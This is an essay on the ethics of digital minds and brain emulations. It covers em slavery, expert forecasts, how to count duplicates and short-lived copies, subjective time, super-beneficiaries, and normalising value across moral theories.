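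Historical rates of slavery would be a poor guide to how many ems would be enslaved. Most slaves were captured in war, and their numbers usually dwindled afterwards because raising a child for future labour was rarely profitable. Slaveholders could copy ems instead of capturing more people or raising children. Hanson notes that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved a single productive em, copies of it could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. The share of ems in slavery would then depend almost entirely on the number of such jobs.

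A reader of Hanson's review observed that copying also removes one of the main reasons to own slaves. Slavery is most profitable when free workers are scarce and expensive. If free ems earn $100.10 a year and cost $100 to run, an owner saves at most 10 cents a year by enslaving one, and monitoring it could easily cost more. Slavery would be worthwhile only if fear made ems produce more. But the same reader noted that an owner could instill fear with little effort by raising one em under brutal punishment and then copying it, since every copy would remember the punishment.

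This makes it important to know whether a frightened mind works better than a willing one, and the evidence from humans is poor. Caplan relies on the example of Soviet nuclear scientists. When Hanson objected that Soviet and Nazi slaves were generally unproductive, Caplan answered that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output. Hanson relies on research on worker motivation, but as Caplan says, nearly all of those workers were free to quit. A reader, John Hare, employed a man first on day release from prison and later as a free worker, and found him more productive when free. In an em economy, firms could run that experiment with thousands of identical workers, and competition would spread whichever treatment made them more productive.

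The argument about docility has a similar weakness, because it relies on averages across many people. An employer of ems needs to find only one person who is both brilliant and docile, or to edit a brilliant person to be docile. Hanson found no data on whether docile slaves were worth more, but buyers in the American South did pay extra for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which gives Caplan some support. Against Caplan, Hanson cites personality research in which docility is associated with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive, but also with agreeableness, which helps.

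Hanson's best reason for optimism is how ems would begin. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first ems would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or, as he writes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, people killed against their will. He expects the volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that bans slavery. That would give ems a good start, but it wouldn't protect them for long if attitudes changed, and Hanson says he can't offer much assurance that attitudes would stay the same. Whoever held a volunteer's file could keep copying it after the original agreement was no longer honored.

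Caplan's two main predictions also have very different implications for wellbeing. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on scaring them. If he is right about docility, most ems would rarely experience the terror he also describes. Owners who can restore saved copies have even less need for threats, since they can immediately replace a tired or rebellious worker with a copy saved that morning. A trillion terrorised ems would make the future worse than extinction on almost any view that counts their suffering. If the ems were contented instead, the future might be better than extinction on the total view, although many people would still think it wrong to own them.

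### What specialists expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no particular expertise. Caviola and Saad asked them all to consider only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

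The median respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of this happening was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The differences between groups suggest that this affected the results. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 per cent among digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among academics, and only 15 per cent among forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to tell us much. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Its 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 70 per cent for the chance of AI systems with subjective experience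 by 2100, close to the smaller survey's 65 per cent, although the larger survey didn't require the systems to have a human capacity for wellbeing.

For the questions about growth and wellbeing, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long it would then take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for wellbeing as various numbers of humans.

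| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer. People who expected fast growth often argued that a company able to train one digital mind would already own enough computers to run many copies. Rapid growth could make the world much better or much worse, because capacity is the potential to do either well or badly.

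Fifty-two respondents also rated the overall wellbeing of digital minds ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5, the mean 4.4 and the standard deviation 1.5. A fifth expected the balance to be negative. The median implies that at least half chose a positive answer, so at most about 30 per cent chose neutral. Optimists therefore outnumbered pessimists, but not by enough to be reassuring if a billion minds were about to be created. On theories that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, even a slightly positive balance could count as a bad outcome.

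These answers don't apply directly to Hanson's scenario. They concern the first decade of machine-learning systems, not a mature economy of copied humans, and the median respondent gave brain simulations only a 15 per cent chance of being the first digital minds. The respondents' reasons are more useful, because many also apply to ems. Optimists thought that happy minds might be more productive and stable, that designers could make success at a task feel good, and that digital minds might be able to edit away their own misery. Pessimists expected people to use digital minds as tools, give them monotonous work and ignore signs of distress. Several worried that a system might suffer intensely during training, before anyone put it to work.

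Designers can set out to give a digital mind a good life only if they realise they are creating a mind. A firm that doesn't know its product can feel will make it happy only by accident, or because its happiness happens to be good for business. Respondents disagreed sharply about what share of digital minds would be created intentionally. One large group said almost none and another said almost all, and the median answer was 37 per cent.

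## How to count digital minds against humans

Even if we knew that ems enjoy their lives, we wouldn't know how much wellbeing a trillion of them have. If a thousand of them are having exactly the same experiences, they might count as one. If most of them last an afternoon, those could be separate short lives or parts of a few long ones. An em that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year might gain a thousand times as much wellbeing as a human does in that year, or only the same amount. Some digital minds might also be able to feel far more at any moment than humans can.

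### Exact duplicates

Suppose two computers run the same em in identical virtual rooms, so that both go through exactly the same steps. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are two streams of experience or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

One of his arguments is that if Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no agony to the world, so nobody concerned only with suffering could object to it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. Such a copy may well exist, because the universe could be infinite, and chance processes in an infinite universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. In that case, Unification implies that nothing we did could create or prevent any pain or pleasure.

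*Re: Bostrom Paper*, a 2008 mailing-list reply, called this last step "wishful thinking". A view can indeed be terrible for ethics and still be correct. But the reply preserves ethics by saying that some histories are more common than others, and it is hard to see what that means if identical experiences never count more than once.

Bostrom also gives a non-ethical argument for counting identical experiences separately. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers get 3.1 degrees through freak errors. We trust our reading because, if 2.7 is correct, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. If identical experiences counted only once, the two readings would be equally common, and our reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

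The only published defence of Unification that Bostrom found came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap one small piece at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, no single swap seems to move you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout.

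In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) raises a further possibility, that trillions of replicas might form a single awareness that experiences trillions of times more than we do. The total view would value that awareness as much as trillions of separate ones, but a critical-level view would treat it as one life.

The dispute makes little difference for most of Hanson's economy, because copies diverge as soon as they start different tasks. It matters much more on some linear views, where the ideal future repeats a single moment of bliss in every galaxy, because if Unification is true, all those repetitions are worth no more than one.

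Duplication doesn't always give a whole number of minds either. Bostrom imagines sliding a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component of a computer running a mind. Once no current can cross the sheet, there are two computers, each able to run without the other. But if the insulation leaks a little, there is no obvious point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom thinks that the quantity of experience could be a fraction, and that a computer with unreliable parts might, on a lucky run, produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain in that mind would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. A count of ems would then depend on hardware details that no em could notice.

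### Copies that last an afternoon

Suppose again that an em's subjective century is worth 50 units, or half a unit a year. One afternoon the em makes a thousand copies of itself. Each copy does a four-hour task and is then deleted. Together the copies experience 4,000 hours. At the same rate, those hours add about 0.23 units on the total view, whether the copies are separate lives or parts of the original's life.

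On a critical-level view, the value of making the copies depends on whether they count as parts of the original's life or as separate lives, as it does for Hanson's short-lived spurs. With the level at 5, the original alone contributes 45. If the copies are parts of its life, the contribution rises slightly, to 45.23. If each copy is a separate life, there are 1,001 lives, and the contribution is 50.23 − 5,005, or about −4,955. Making the copies then causes a loss of about 5,000, roughly a hundred times the value of the original's life.

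Crediting each copy with the whole life it remembers might avoid the disaster, but it would count the same childhood a thousand and one times. If the original was fifty years old at the time, each copy would have a lifetime wellbeing of about 25 and would contribute 20.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. One reason to see it as another instance is that people sometimes take a sedative that erases their memory of an afternoon, and nobody thinks that a short life has ended. But a copy and its original can have different experiences at the same time, which a sedated patient can't. If the copy is in agony while the original relaxes, neither feels what the other feels, and the original's pleasure doesn't relieve the copy's pain. There would be a stronger case for counting the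 copy as part of the original's life if its memories could be transferred back to the original.

Deletion raises the same question. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing "obsolete" minds and replacing them with more productive ones, so the number of deaths could be enormous even relative to the number of minds alive at any time. These minds would be mature at birth and able to live for a very long time, which might make an early death a great deprivation. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts short, even the total view has to subtract something for each death. If each deletion subtracted 0.001 units, deleting the thousand copies would subtract 1 unit, over four times what they gained by existing.

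Aaronson thinks how bad it is to delete an em depends on whether other copies remain. In his view, much of our horror at murder comes from losing something irreplaceable, as does our horror at the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Deleting an em's last copy deserves that full horror, but deleting one of several is at worst like damaging property, since somebody can restore the em from a backup. He adds that nobody knows whether a biological brain could be copied well enough for this, because quantum mechanics may prevent it. If it does, people who die could not be restored from backups.

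The website Exolymph (2016) replied to the similar argument that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program is "at most like assault". It asked readers to imagine ten conscious copies of a person that had begun to diverge, and argued that killing five of them would plainly be wrong because each is aware of itself.

Aaronson's argument concerns what the world loses when a copy is deleted, which depends on how much that copy had that no other copy has. Deleting an em that was backed up this morning loses a few hours of memories, but if the last backup was ten years ago, it loses ten years of them. Exolymph's argument concerns what the copy itself loses, and a backup replaces that only if the restored em is the same person. Both losses could be small for a copy that has existed for only an afternoon. But an em that has lived separately for a decade has its own life, however many other copies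 there are.

### Calendar time and subjective time

A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed have a quadrillion subjective years of experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think wellbeing should be measured in subjective time, so all those years count. If calendar time is the right measure, the total is only a trillion years.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that nobody has explained why subjective time should matter in itself, that is, why a pain that feels longer should be worse when its intensity and clock duration stay the same. A person in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five, so any difference must lie in how time feels, not in beliefs about it. Mogensen examines two theories of what that feeling is.

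The first theory compares the speed of thought with the speed of outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, time seemed to slow down because his thoughts had sped up. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because one's thoughts race while it lasts. The theory also fits ems poorly, since an em would notice nothing unusual if its virtual world sped up along with it.

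According to the second theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Some evidence for frames is that people who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. But Mogensen denies that counting frames can be the basic measure of pain. A mind whose experience flowed continuously might have no frames, yet eight hours of pain would still be worse for it than one second.

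The best explanation he can find for why frames might matter is that each one is a flash of experience followed by a gap of unconsciousness. If a faster mind has shorter gaps between flashes of the same length, pain fills more of each minute, and that is surely worse. This explanation limits how much speed can matter, though. If a flash lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, removing the gaps altogether multiplies the time in pain by

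*(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x*.

If conscious experience comes in flashes of 20 milliseconds with gaps of 60 between them, greater speed could make a pain at most four times as bad. A thousandfold increase would be possible only if humans were unconscious for 99.9 per cent of their waking lives. In either case, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

Many people find the case for counting subjective time more convincing when they think about simulations. Mogensen describes a woman, Simone, whose neural activity is recorded from birth to death. After she dies, engineers use the record to simulate her whole life several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same joys and sorrows in the same order, and none can tell how fast her simulation is running. It seems natural to conclude that all these lives are equally good.

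Mogensen thinks one experience can be better or worse than another even if the mind having them can't tell them apart. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. If we pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, there is no moment at which the mind could tell which pain it was having, yet the longer pain is still worse.

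This example doesn't closely match Simone's case, because the mind in pain for two seconds does twice as much processing as the mind in pain for one, while every simulation of Simone does the same amount. Someone who measures experience by processing can therefore agree that two seconds of pain are worse than one and still count Simone's lives as equal. Mogensen answers that abstract models of computation leave out time, which a complete theory of the mind would have to include. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Welfare and Felt Duration* tries to avoid such models by comparing two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

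Another reader raised a practical point in a comment on Mogensen's summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves, and that wait may matter no more than a dreamless sleep. If so, slowing an em this way makes its life longer by the calendar without adding experience, and even someone who counted only the clock time filled with experience would have to ignore the extra time.

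In the summary, Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30 per cent, although he says his view isn't very stable. Jason Schukraft, whose research inspired the paper, had put it at 70 per cent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that subjective time is the right measure for ems, and that an em runs 1,000 times as fast as a human. If a human year is worth the same on both measures, a calendar year of the em's life is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 human years. But if the em's year is worth the same on both measures, a human year is worth 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8 of an em's year, so the em's year is worth only about 1.25 human years. So the discount we should apply to fast minds, given our doubt about the measure, depends on which unit we hold fixed.

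Digital futures can still score well when value is counted by calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that, up to speeds well above ours, doubling an em's speed takes roughly twice the hardware. The computers that run one em at a thousand times human speed could therefore run about a thousand ems at human speed. The two arrangements are equally good by subjective time, but the thousand slower ems are a thousand times better by calendar time. Mogensen's argument therefore lowers the score of Hanson's economy of fast ems much more than that of a civilisation free to run its minds slowly.

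### Minds that gain more than humans do

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by needing few resources to run or by having more wellbeing in each moment.

Pleasure and pain evolved in humans to steer behaviour, so boredom, satiety and tolerance wear our pleasures down. Designers of digital minds could leave these limits out, and might also make pleasures more intense than any human can feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating improves its reproductive prospects nearly as much per second, so our worst pains are probably stronger than our best pleasures. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains, but it could also be made to feel worse agony than any human can.

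Other theories of wellbeing also allow for super-beneficiaries. If a life goes well when its owner's preferences are satisfied, a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars does very well with almost no resources. Some philosophers would not count such an odd preference, but a digital mind could also want love and knowledge and find them easily in a virtual world. If friendship, achievement and virtue are good in themselves, a digital mind could have more friends for longer, pursue projects without tiring, and never do anything wrong.

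The best size for a digital mind depends on how its wellbeing grows with the resources it needs. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use, resources do the most good in vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are best. It would be something of a coincidence if minds of exactly human size were best.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to...*, objects to Shulman and Bostrom listing rapid copying among the ways to get more wellbeing from given resources. Rapid copying makes digital minds numerous but doesn't show that each one uses energy well. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the arguments about running costs and pleasure.

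If super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that they should get all resources, even if humanity perishes. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving them 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian should find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy could be so rich that 0.01 per cent of it would far exceed all present wealth.

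All of this assumes that we can compare a digital mind's wellbeing with ours. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo explain why that might be difficult, starting with animals. Suppose the best and worst states any creature can be in are 1 and −1. An elephant's range might run from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10 per cent as badly off as it can be is then at −0.09. An ant at 50 per cent of its worst is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off.

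Nobody can observe these ranges directly, so researchers have to estimate them from evidence such as behaviour or the brain's capacity to process information. They can do this because animals share much of their evolutionary history and anatomy, but a digital mind may share neither. It might have an internal state that makes it avoid certain outcomes, as pain does in us, yet there might be no way to tell how bad that state is compared with a toothache. In the worst case, its feelings and ours would be too different in kind to compare even in principle.

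Fischer and Sebo still think it is worth trying to compare the wellbeing of digital minds and humans. People once doubted that wellbeing could be compared between two humans, and later that it could be compared between species, but rough methods now exist for both. A rough comparison is often enough, and sometimes we only need to know whether a life is good or bad. Unlike ants, digital minds might also be able to describe their feelings, although we would first need reasons to trust their descriptions.

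Ems are the easiest digital minds to compare with humans, since an em has the organisation of a human brain and can rate its pain out of ten as its original did. Designers have more room to create super-beneficiaries as they move away from that organisation, but there is also less basis for measuring how well those minds are doing, so the largest estimates of digital wellbeing rest on the weakest comparisons with humans.

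### One population counted four ways

Suppose an em era lasts one calendar year. At any moment a trillion ems are running at a thousand times human speed, and their lives are modestly good, at 0.1 units a year. Ten computers run exact duplicates of each em in case hardware fails, so only 100 billion of the trillion are distinct. Each em works for one subjective day before its employer deletes it and starts a fresh copy. All of them descend from a thousand human originals.

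The alternative is ten billion humans who each live for a century at 0.5 units a year. With a critical level of 5, each human contributes 45 units, and together they contribute 0.45 trillion.

The first row of the table counts every duplicate, measures wellbeing in subjective time, and treats all the day-long copies as parts of a thousand very long lives. The ems then have 10¹⁵ years of experience, each worth 0.1 units, and the critical level subtracts only 5,000 units. Each later row changes one of these choices.

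| Exact duplicates | Day-long copies | Measure of time | Total for the ems, in trillions | Rank against the humans (0.45 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count | Parts of 1,000 lives | Subjective | 100 | Above |
| Add nothing | Parts of 1,000 lives | Subjective | 10 | Above |
| All count | Parts of 1,000 lives | Calendar | 0.1 | Below, but above extinction |
| All count | Separate lives | Subjective | About −1.8 million | Below, and below extinction |

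In the last row, each of the trillion places holds 365,000 short lives, one after another, and the critical level applies to each life. On the total view, that row would match the first, at 100 trillion. If the ems in the third row could gain five times as much wellbeing from each moment, their total would rise to 0.5 trillion and they would rank just above the humans.

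## Where the best and worst ends of the scale lie

Even if we agreed on the ems' total wellbeing, say 100 trillion units, we couldn't convert it to a score out of ten without knowing how much wellbeing earns a 0 and how much earns a 10. Hanson took 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best. But there may be no worst or best case, and even if both exist, they may be so far apart that nearly all the futures in dispute get almost the same score.

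### Whether there is a worst case or a best one

A future with a trillion ems in torment for a million years would be worse with one more tormented em or one more year of torment. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger or its suffering more intense.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne used similar reasoning to argue that God could not have been obliged to create the best possible world, because there is no such world. However many happy beings a world contains, a few more would make it better, and God could put them far enough away to disturb nobody. Grover points out in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds* that if adding lives worth living always makes a world better, the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. Swinburne could reply that only lives above some higher level of wellbeing improve a world,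 but then many of the lives people actually lead might not make it any better. The argument also fails if, as Leibniz claimed, a world could be infinite in a way that leaves no room for addition.

The argument that there is no worst world is compatible with the procreation asymmetry, which implies that an extra life of torment makes a world worse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful limit on how bad a future can be is implausible. If *x* units of misery have a value of −*x*/(*x* + 1), as in the earlier example of a bounded view, a world with 999 units of misery and nothing good has a value of −0.999, and no further misery could lower that by more than 0.001. If we value good and bad separately by the same formula, slightly more than a thousandth of a unit of happiness would make up for any amount of additional torment. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying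 the formula, it would be worth risking any amount of additional torment for any chance above one in a thousand of cancelling out the existing misery.

We can keep the scale finite by considering only feasible futures, since a civilisation can reach only a limited amount of matter and energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is one such end point. A matching worst future would be at the 0.01th percentile, but someone could instead choose the 0.001th percentile, which would be worse. The end points must also stay fixed, because if we recalculated the best feasible future after every improvement in our prospects, a reform that made all outcomes better would also raise the standard and might appear to achieve nothing.

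### Where extinction falls between 0 and 10

Let extinction without successors have a value of 0, the best future a value of 1 and the worst a value of −*k*. The number *k* says how many times as bad the worst future is as the best is good. To put a future worth *v* on a scale from 0 to 10, we add *k* to its value, divide by the distance from worst to best, and multiply by ten:

*score = 10 × (v + k) / (1 + k)*.

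Extinction therefore scores 10*k*/(1 + *k*). If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, extinction scores 5, and a future that scores 2 is worse than extinction. If the worst is 10,000 times as bad, extinction scores 9.999, and every better future scores between 9.999 and 10. A human future worth 0.2 and a digital one worth 0.8 would score 9.9992 and 9.9998. Both futures and extinction would score 10 when rounded to one decimal place.

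We can also run the formula backwards to find out what Hanson's scores would mean for different values of *k*.

| Value of the worst future | Score for extinction | Human persistence (scored 2) | Em future (scored 5) | Em future without humans (scored 4.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| −0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.3625 |
| −1 | 5 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.02 |
| −4 | 8 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.55 |
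| −10,000 | 9.999 | −7,999.8 | −4,999.5 | −5,099.5 |

The last three columns give values on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. In every row, the gain from ems is still thirty times the loss of biological humans, but the comparison with extinction changes. If the best and worst futures are equally far from extinction, Hanson's em future is as good as extinction, and losing the biological humans makes it slightly worse. If the worst future is four times as bad as the best is good, all three of his futures are much worse than extinction. A factor of four is the low end of the weight that MacAskill gives to suffering relative to happiness, and it would apply if the worst future contained as much suffering as the best contained happiness.

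Hanson can hardly have meant this, since he thinks ordinary human lives and em lives are worth living. Human persistence is better than extinction on his scale only if the worst case is less than a quarter as bad as the best case is good. His "worst case" is no better defined than the "hell" he complained about at Econlib. He may have been thinking of the worst future with a realistic chance of happening, or just meant that 2 is low and 5 is in the middle.

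The top of the scale is just as uncertain. On a linear view, with extinction at 0, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would score 10 if it could go no further. The same civilisation would score almost 0 if it could have reached billions of other galaxies, although nobody in it would be any worse off.

### Which outcomes to use as anchors

Using the worst and best futures as anchors keeps every score between 0 and 10, but each score then depends on two extremes that nobody can describe in detail. The score also doesn't show whether a future is better than extinction.

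With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the sign of a score shows whether a future is better or worse than extinction, and we can score the other futures without knowing how bad the worst one is. The top of the scale still depends on how much of the universe we can reach, but within a single moral theory this doesn't affect how smaller futures rank against each other. If the best feasible future turns out to be a billion times better than we thought, their scores all shrink by the same factor.

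A more familiar unit might be human persistence, with extinction still at 0. To convert Hanson's scores to this unit, we would need a score for extinction, which he never gave. If extinction scores 0 on his scale, his em future is worth 2.5 human futures. If it scores 1, the em future is worth 4, and if it scores 1.9, 31. For the em future to be worth 10,000 human futures, as the total view suggests for digital and human futures on Earth, extinction would have to score about 1.9997.

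If the unit of the scale is a familiar outcome, such as human persistence, discoveries about distant galaxies don't change its size. But moral theories disagree about familiar outcomes too. A negative utilitarian may think human persistence is worse than extinction, in which case it can't serve as a positive unit.

### When the universe turns out to be bigger

The choice of anchors matters much more to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. A natural approach is to score each future on every theory and average the scores, weighting each theory by how likely one thinks it is to be true (one's credence in it). If the theories use different units, the average depends on the rule for converting between them, which is called a normalisation.

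Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every theory assumes that the difference in value between those two outcomes is equally large on all theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought.

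Suppose you divide your credence equally between a linear view and a bounded one. Before the discovery, a policy would gain 0.001 of the value of the best feasible future on the linear view, but lose 0.0002 on the bounded view. The average is (0.001 − 0.0002)/2 = 0.0004, so you favour the policy. After the discovery, the best feasible future is a billion times better on the linear view, so the policy's gain is only 10⁻¹² of its value. On the bounded view, the best future was already close to the limit, so the policy's loss is still about 0.0002. The average is now about −0.0001, so you oppose the policy even though its effects haven't changed.

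It is hard to see why the existence of distant galaxies should make the linear view almost irrelevant to a policy that affects only Earth, even if the view keeps its influence overall because it would still count heavily in a choice about whether to settle those galaxies. Dividing by the distance from the worst feasible future to the best, or from the worst to extinction, has the same problem.

Making theories agree about a familiar case doesn't always avoid this problem either. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider the total view and the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters. If the theories agree about worlds with one person, then raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit in a world of eight billion people is worth eight billion units on the total view and one on the average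 view. The total view will then decide almost every question about population, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true. If the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will decide almost everything.

### A choice that depends on the normalisation

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with an imagined person who gives equal credence to three utilitarian theories. The first puts no limit on value in either direction, the second limits it both above and below, and the third limits it only above. The common-sense utopia here is the happy society of a hundred billion people described earlier.

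| Outcome | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

Common-sense utopia averages 1.6001/3, or about 0.533, so it is as good as a 53.3 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The paper gives this chance as 54 per cent.

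This person then chooses between two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. A rush to create digital minds might resemble the upside-focused option if it would probably lead to a flourishing civilisation but could also lead to slavery on a vast scale.

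With extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the expected values are as follows.

| Option | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.05009 | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3 | −333 |

The safety-focused option wins by an enormous margin because, under the third theory, the worst future is so bad that a 10 per cent chance of it outweighs everything else. The upside-focused option would win only if that chance were below about one in 20,000, assuming the rest of the 10 per cent is added to the chance of extinction.

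We can now divide each theory's values by its range, the distance from its worst future to its best. The range is 2 for the first two theories and 10,001 for the third.

| Option | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.025 | 0.385 | 0.00008 | 0.14 |
| Upside-focused | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.17 |

The overall ranking has reversed, although each theory ranks the options as before and two of the three still favour safety. A 10 per cent chance of the worst future can now lower an option's value by at most a tenth of a theory's range, however terrible that future is. On this scale, the theory with no limits favours the upside more strongly than either of the others favours safety.

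Suppose a theory mirrors the third, so that its best future is 10,000 times as good as its worst is bad. If we set its best future at 1, its worst becomes −0.0001, so even a certainty of the worst would hardly affect the average. Setting the distance from extinction to the best future at 1 therefore gives more weight to theories on which the most is at stake in disaster than to those on which the most is at stake in success. Dividing by the full range treats the two theories alike.

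But dividing by the range has a different bias, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate with Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that classes every act as either permissible or forbidden, and forbids lying. After normalisation, one lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the first. Under this method, Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001 per cent. A theory that sorts futures only by whether humanity survives would have a similar advantage over theories that distinguish many degrees of value.

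### Giving every theory an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that variance normalisation is the best way to give theories with equal credence equal influence over decisions. This method divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, so that all theories have the same spread. The scaling therefore depends on the values a theory assigns to all futures, including those between the best and the worst.

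One argument for this method is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from indifference. If we plot a theory's values for two options on a graph, the indifferent theories lie along the diagonal. A theory that assigns the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from that line as one that assigns them 3 and 4, and its standard deviation is also five times as large. Theories at equal distances from the line therefore have equal standard deviations. This holds for straight-line distance, but another measure of distance would lead to dividing by the range.

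Another argument for variance normalisation comes from voting. Suppose we don't yet know how our credence will be divided among theories. A tiny increase in our credence in one theory should then improve our choices, as judged by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only variance normalisation achieves this, provided that we use the same normalisation to make the choices and to measure the improvement.

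The method needs a weight for each possible future, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In one of their examples, a theory gives four options values of 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another gives the same options 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. Splitting the fourth option into two trivially different versions, and counting each as a full option, raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Describing an em economy as two futures, one with blue virtual skies and one with green, could therefore change how much influence a theory gets. Dividing the original option's weight between its two versions prevents this.

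Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base the weights of moral theories on a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign before seeing any evidence. A discovery about the size of the universe doesn't change that prior, so it doesn't change the weights. Variance normalisation can also handle many theories that have no best or worst possible world, but only if extreme values are improbable enough. For example, the variance is finite if each tenfold increase in value is a thousand times less likely than the last, but if each is only ten times less likely, the variance is infinite and the method fails.

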